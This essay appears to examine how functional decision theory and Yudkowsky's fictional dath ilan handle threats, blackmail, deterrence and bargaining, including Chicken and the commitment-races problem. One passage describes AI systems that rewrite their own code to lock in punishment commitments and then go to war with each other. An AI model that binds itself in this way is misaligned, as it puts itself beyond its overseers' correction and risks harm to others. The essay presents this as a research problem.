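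The children's lesson, as quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, describes that purpose as ensuring that neither side expects to gain by distorting its estimate of what is fair. A proposer who offers $5 loses nothing to a responder who follows the rule. A responder who vows to reject anything under $9 is making a threat, because they are trying to get more than a fair share, even though both responders refuse low offers. Some readers have concluded that Yudkowsky's idea of a threat must depend on fairness. If so, it is only as clear as the fair point. "I will reject anything below half" is reasonable when both players did the same work, but may be extortion when the proposer did most of it.

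One reader asked Yudkowsky why he would recommend withholding a vote from a disappointing candidate but not voting for the opponent, which seemed to the reader to be a stronger form of the same thing. The reader reported that Yudkowsky answered with an example about the sale of an artwork. The buyer would gain $1 million from the trade and values their own life at $1 billion. The seller could refuse the trade with a probability of 10% or shoot the buyer with a probability of 0.01%, and either would cost the buyer $100,000 on average. Yudkowsky agreed that the impact was similar but said that the decision theory was not.

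A natural way to separate these cases is to ask whether the other person ends up worse off than if you had never turned up. By that test, shooting a buyer makes him worse off, but refusing to sell to him doesn't. Keltham's weapons would leave the gods far worse off. His excuse is that he really would rather use them, and a responder who turns down $4 can't say the same. The story therefore seems to allow two kinds of harm: doing what you would have done anyway, and withholding your cooperation from someone who asks for more than a fair share of what it produces. Both seem sensible, but the definition of a threat exempts only the first.

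Readers have tried this out on a silk merchant in the desert. A highwayman demands half of the silk and will otherwise burn all of it. He has contributed nothing, so his fair share is nothing, and the merchant should refuse him even if he asks for 1%. A more sophisticated highwayman says that he has influence with most of the gangs in the next twenty miles, and offers safe passage for a percentage. He is selling something, and the merchant has to estimate the danger, work out a fair price and perhaps roll some dice. (Unless, of course, he sent the gangs.)

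Shopping raises the same problem in a milder form. One reader argued that it can be rational to spend $6 on a trip across town to save $5, because local shops will charge less if they know that customers would do this. Another replied that the local shop may have higher costs that prevent it from charging less. Customers who shopped across town could then drive it out of business, and everyone nearby would have to make the $6 trip from then on.

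### Deterrence

In a review, L Rudolf L points out that Yudkowsky wants agents to ignore threats and also to deter others from making trouble, but one side's deterrent may look like a threat to the other. For example, a country promises massive nuclear retaliation only to prevent an attack. Once it has been attacked, it may gain nothing by killing millions of the attacker's citizens. One reader joked that "threaten" is an irregular verb, since people call their own threats deterrence and everyone else's blackmail. The reader added that morality can't settle the matter, because villains need a decision theory too.

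The usual reply again relies on fairness. A country deterred from invading another keeps everything it already had, so two countries can both have such deterrents without either extorting the other. This works as long as they agree about who owns what. If they don't, we can't use the definition of a threat to decide who is right. For example, if both claim a province and one promises war should the other's troops enter it, the country making the promise will say it is defending its territory, and the other will say it is being told to give some up.

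The reply also leaves open how much harm a deterrent may do. The dath ilani rule for unfair offers is deliberately mild, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys far more than the attacker could have hoped to gain, and a false alarm could set it off. The fairness argument may show that a country is entitled to insist on peace, but a further argument is needed to show that it should do so through nuclear deterrence.

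Dath ilan itself sometimes goes beyond the mild rule. In the story, a dath ilani whose shirt has been stolen may spend more than the shirt is worth on tracking down the thief. The total damage is smaller if the first victim does this than if everyone waits for the tenth victim to do it. The victim accepts a loss to discourage theft, so the chase has the same structure as a threat. It seems acceptable because the thief had no fair claim to the shirt.

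### Bandits who might mean it

Suppose bandits tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. As readers understand Yudkowsky, this demand doesn't count as a threat if the bandits would really rather kill the farmers and take everything than leave with nothing. The farmers may then reasonably hand over the wheat. One reader objected that this greatly weakens the policy of not giving in, because every gang of bandits now has a reason to pretend it would attack anyway, and the farmers have to work out who is bluffing.

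How badly this goes depends on how many gangs are bluffing. Suppose a gang demands 50 sacks of wheat, and an attack would be as bad for the farmers as losing 1,000 sacks. If the farmers always refuse, they lose the equivalent of 1,000 sacks to each genuine gang and nothing to bluffers. If they always pay, they lose only 50 sacks to each genuine gang, but they also lose 50 to each bluffing gang that hears about it. Paying is better for them unless it attracts more than 19 bluffers for every genuine gang. The farmers could therefore be right to pay even when nearly all of the wheat goes to bandits who would never have attacked.

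A defender of Yudkowsky's view asked what simpler policy the reader had in mind. The reader suggested never giving in to a demand when someone credibly says they will harm you if you refuse. This is simpler, but it would have the farmers ignore their landlord. Any workable policy has to consider what the other side would do anyway. But the objection still stands, because the farmers have no reliable way to find that out.

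L Rudolf L has remarked that the novel's gods are "quite fine-tuned" to make functional decision theory important, and their ability to check what others really prefer is a large part of this. Farmers can only look at how the bandits behave. A determined gang could also stop bluffing and recruit men who enjoy killing, or train its members until they do. Keltham would not risk making that kind of change to himself. By the story's standard, the farmers should refuse this gang even though the men will then attack, because its leaders created the willingness to kill as a way to collect the wheat.

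## Whether functional decision theory supports refusing threats

FDT supports refusing some threats, and which ones depends largely on how well the threatener can predict the victim. Yudkowsky and Soares give the theory as a formula:

**FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]**

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, and *a* is an action it could take. *P* is the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities. *G* is a map of which facts depend on which, including mathematical facts such as what a given function outputs. *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is the average of that value over the possible outcomes. The "do" operation sets one item on the map to a chosen value and recalculates only the items that depend on it. Here that item is the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given those beliefs and observations. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest average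 value.

CDT's formula, argmaxₐ E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ], differs from FDT's in two ways. It varies only the physical act, so any earlier prediction of the act stays the same. It also treats the observation as settled, while FDT uses the observation only to pick out which output to vary and lets what the agent sees vary too. This second difference is why an FDT agent can refuse a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived.

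### The paper's blackmail case

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter, and from then on only the victim can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right.

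A victim who follows CDT reads the letter and sees a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The victim pays, and the blackmailer started the program because she knew this would happen. A victim who follows FDT considers what would happen if their decision procedure output "pay" or "refuse" on reading such a letter. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the victim loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she never starts the program, so no letter is sent and the victim loses nothing. The victim therefore refuses.

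Now suppose that she sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If this happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. The victim refuses even with the letter in hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the $1,000,000 is about to go. If it happens 0.11% of the time, refusing costs $1,100 and the victim pays. (The paper prints this second figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

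So FDT contains no general rule against paying blackmail. Refusing is better on average only if the rate of threats against payers, divided by the rate against refusers, is greater than the harm divided by the demand. Here the refuser risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so the blackmailer must be wrong about refusers less than once in a thousand for refusing to be better. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver has to be right only slightly more than half the time for paying to be better, because the traveller risks just $1,000 to save a life.

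For the aliens who want $5, refusers would have to face the demand less than once for every 200 trillion times that payers did, even if the universe were worth only $1 quadrillion. Aliens who could simulate dath ilan perfectly might meet this standard. But dath ilan would also refuse aliens who predict badly or don't care whether it would pay, and FDT would normally recommend giving those aliens the $5.

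### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal that rejected it, and he later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

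At these stakes, FDT might well recommend paying, as he does. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if refusers are blackmailed less than a millionth as often as payers. But he could make the blackmailer accurate enough that FDT would recommend refusing, and he would still recommend paying.

Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT does better. Among people who receive the letter, followers of CDT do much better. Followers of FDT do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer letters, and Schwarz thinks this would matter to an engineer building a successful agent. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Blackmailers would leave that agent alone too. Many people seem to resist blackmail this way, though adding pride changes what the agent wants. Schwarz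 accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT.

His technical complaint is about the "do" in the formula, which stands for supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so it would follow both that the blackmailer would send a letter and that she wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by assuming that the agent already has the map *G*, which shows what depends on what. Researchers have methods for mapping causes from experiments, but nobody has a method for making this wider kind of map.

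A commenter replied to Schwarz that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no follower of FDT ever receives the letter, and if she predicts very well, it happens too rarely to cancel FDT's advantage. Schwarz agreed that FDT does better on average for selfish agents. He preferred to judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but said he couldn't prove that this was the right test. Another reply was that the "you" reading the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing prevents the real letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real. The argument that you may exist only in her prediction is stronger if she predicts by running a detailed simulation than if she has read the victim's diary.

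Heighn, another defender of FDT, argued that its followers "virtually never get blackmailed". *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that doing better on average doesn't make the act itself rational, which is much the same answer causal theorists give about the hitchhiker.

### A driver who has already committed

The paper's blackmailer adapts to her victims by leaving alone those who would refuse. Other opponents commit first and leave the victim to adapt. In Chicken, for example, a driver may throw out the steering wheel before you have decided what to do.

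One reader extended the dath ilani rule for unfair offers to this case. The two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of 2 points each. If the other driver instead commits to going straight, he gets 5 points when you swerve and loses 100 in a crash. If you swerve with probability *p*, he averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which equals 2 when *p* is 102/105, or about 97.1%. If you swerve 97% of the time, he averages 1.85 and would have done better to accept the coin toss.

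The same calculation works for other games. Let *F* be what the other side would get from a fair deal, *W* what it gets if you give in, and *C* what it gets if you don't. You give in with a probability just below (*F* − *C*)/(*W* − *C*). In the ultimatum game a rejected proposer gets nothing, so *C* is zero and the limit is the familiar *F*/*W*. In Chicken you can give in much more often, because a crash is so bad for the other driver that a 3% chance of one is enough to deter him.

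This rule is very different from never yielding. Someone who never swerved for committed drivers would crash into every one of them. In the paper's blackmail case, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so under the rule the victim would pay about 99.9% of the time. A blackmailer who understood the odds would still expect to lose slightly by trying. The aliens, however, lose nothing by destroying the universe, so *F* and *C* are both zero for them and the rule is never to give in. Dath ilan's flat refusal therefore makes sense as a special case, for threats that the threatener loses nothing by carrying out. The reader also recommended flat refusal when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, which could lead to very large losses.

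### Stones and boulders

A driver with no steering wheel is a bit like a stone with "Threat" written on it, since nothing you do will change the course of either. The reader advised treating the stone just like the driver, because if you always gave way to stones, people would have a reason to make themselves just as unable to respond.

Someone objected that you should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards your car. The reader agreed, as long as the boulder is natural, because nobody rolled it in response to how you would react, and dodging it won't lead to more boulders. But the reader argued that you shouldn't reliably dodge a boulder that somebody pushed to make you swerve, or an opponent who has committed to keep going like a boulder because people usually get out of the way.

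Such an opponent would try to look as natural as possible, so the best policy depends on what you expect to meet. If most of the immovable bargainers you meet used to be movable and have hidden the evidence, you should be suspicious of all of them, even though you will sometimes be hit by a real boulder. One defender of LDT gave the similar example of a rock marked "cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma. An LDT agent alone in the world with this rock would defect, because the rock can't respond. But if nine opponents in ten cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with the rock, the agent should cooperate with it. The same defender thought it would be a mistake to give in to threats, given the agents that really exist, but called this a "pretty-strong guess".

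### The threatener can make the same argument

A target who refuses no matter what the threatener does gives threateners a reason not to make threats, but a threatener who carries out threats no matter what the target does gives targets a reason to comply. Each side would like the other to adapt. The argument for refusing is therefore also an argument for threatening, and FDT doesn't determine which side should adapt.

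This could go wrong in Chicken. Committing to go straight earns 5 points against drivers who swerve and loses 100 against drivers who don't, while the coin toss earns 2. Committing is better if fewer than one driver in 35 would refuse to swerve. An agent following updateless decision theory chooses the policy that looks best before it learns about the other drivers, so it would commit if it started out believing that so few would refuse. It might then keep its commitment even on meeting someone just as stubborn, because others can pressure an agent that would reconsider into swerving.

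Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents who consider only the consequences of their current options and ignore how those options arose. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they are worried about their reputation. They therefore have a reason to commit before they learn what others have committed to, and so before they have thought very much. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily couldn't bind herself to do it.

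Kokotajlo is worried about AI systems, which might make such commitments by altering their own code. In his example, two of them resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they use different formulas for a fair bargain. One treats any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

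One reply is that targets can cooperate. In Chicken, one refuser in 35 is enough to make committing not worthwhile, so a small group could protect everyone if its members survived the crashes. This gives targets an advantage when carrying out a threat would badly hurt the threatener. It doesn't help much when the threatener has nothing to lose, since the threat is then worthwhile even if only one target in a million gives in. Threateners may also have other advantages.

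Yudkowsky has replied that commitment races happen only among agents who behave foolishly when someone looks committed. He would answer an unfair demand by the dath ilani rule, no matter who had committed first. Committing early therefore gains nothing against a person known to follow the rule. But some agents may not know this in time, and those who commit anyway aren't necessarily fools, since the commitment may have looked worthwhile when they made it.

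He also expects very capable agents to find a way to avoid mutual ruin. He began working on decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings would have to defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion here. That suspicion is a good reason to look for a solution. When pressed, he agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

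*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in this solution. The author now hopes only to stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published a research agenda in April 2026, works on a related idea called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before, including when talks fail. They could make threats less destructive without settling who should yield.

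### No derivation yet

Nobody seems to have derived the story's bargaining rules from a formal version of LDT. When a reader asked for such a derivation, another reader recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem. LDT is partly a name for whatever the correct, fully specified theory turns out to be. *Cooperative Oracles* formalized Yudkowsky's earlier bargaining idea, but its model takes each player's view of what is fair as an input.

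The formula in the FDT paper doesn't settle the matter either. It selects a single action, while Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy. They say the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, and bargaining involves several agents. One researcher who has worked on commitment races since 2009 could not see how to generalize Yudkowsky's answer to the ultimatum game, and thought the real solution might just be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can.

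### The dispute over Iran

In 2026 an essay used Iran to argue that refusing threats works badly in practice. It described Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and said that decades of sanctions and bombing had devastated its economy and driven many of its most educated citizens abroad. The essay gave three reasons why refusal had failed to deter:

- The White House is not a single rational actor. A new administration arrives every four to eight years and may convince itself that Iran will fold this time.
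- Iran did not choose its policy as a deterrent. Revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, which the United States and Britain backed, make concessions politically dangerous even when they would help.
- Iran's adversaries have real interests in its nuclear programme and its regional allies, so a compromise may be better for both sides than continued refusal.

The first reason is again the blackmailer's error rate. If new governments keep misjudging Iran, FDT itself may recommend giving in. The second is weaker as an objection to FDT, because a threatener who predicts refusal should be deterred whatever the cause of the refusal, but it does explain why Iran might keep refusing after refusal had stopped being sensible. The third fits the story's definition of a threat, which excludes a country that would attack for its own reasons whether or not Iran could be frightened. We can't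 tell from the essay how many other threats Iran's reputation prevented.

A commenter objected to the essay's premise, arguing that FDT recommends refusal only against someone who can simulate you well and acts on the result, which almost never happens. The commenter said that the rule never to give in comes from dath ilan, not FDT, and that the novel never fully explains it. This seems correct, though the essay's mistake is understandable, since Yudkowsky developed both FDT and the rule, and his readers often discuss them together.

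Some readers treat the novel as a guide to MIRI's research. One called it one of the most comprehensive ways to learn decision theory, and thought the characters' experiences taught more of it than the lectures. Others read much of the plot as a metaphor for creating advanced AI. L Rudolf L agreed that the story conveys Yudkowsky's worldview well, but pointed out that authors naturally write worlds in which their own ideas work. For instance, the novel's gods would seldom make the one-in-a-thousand mistake that would lead a follower of FDT to pay the blackmailer.
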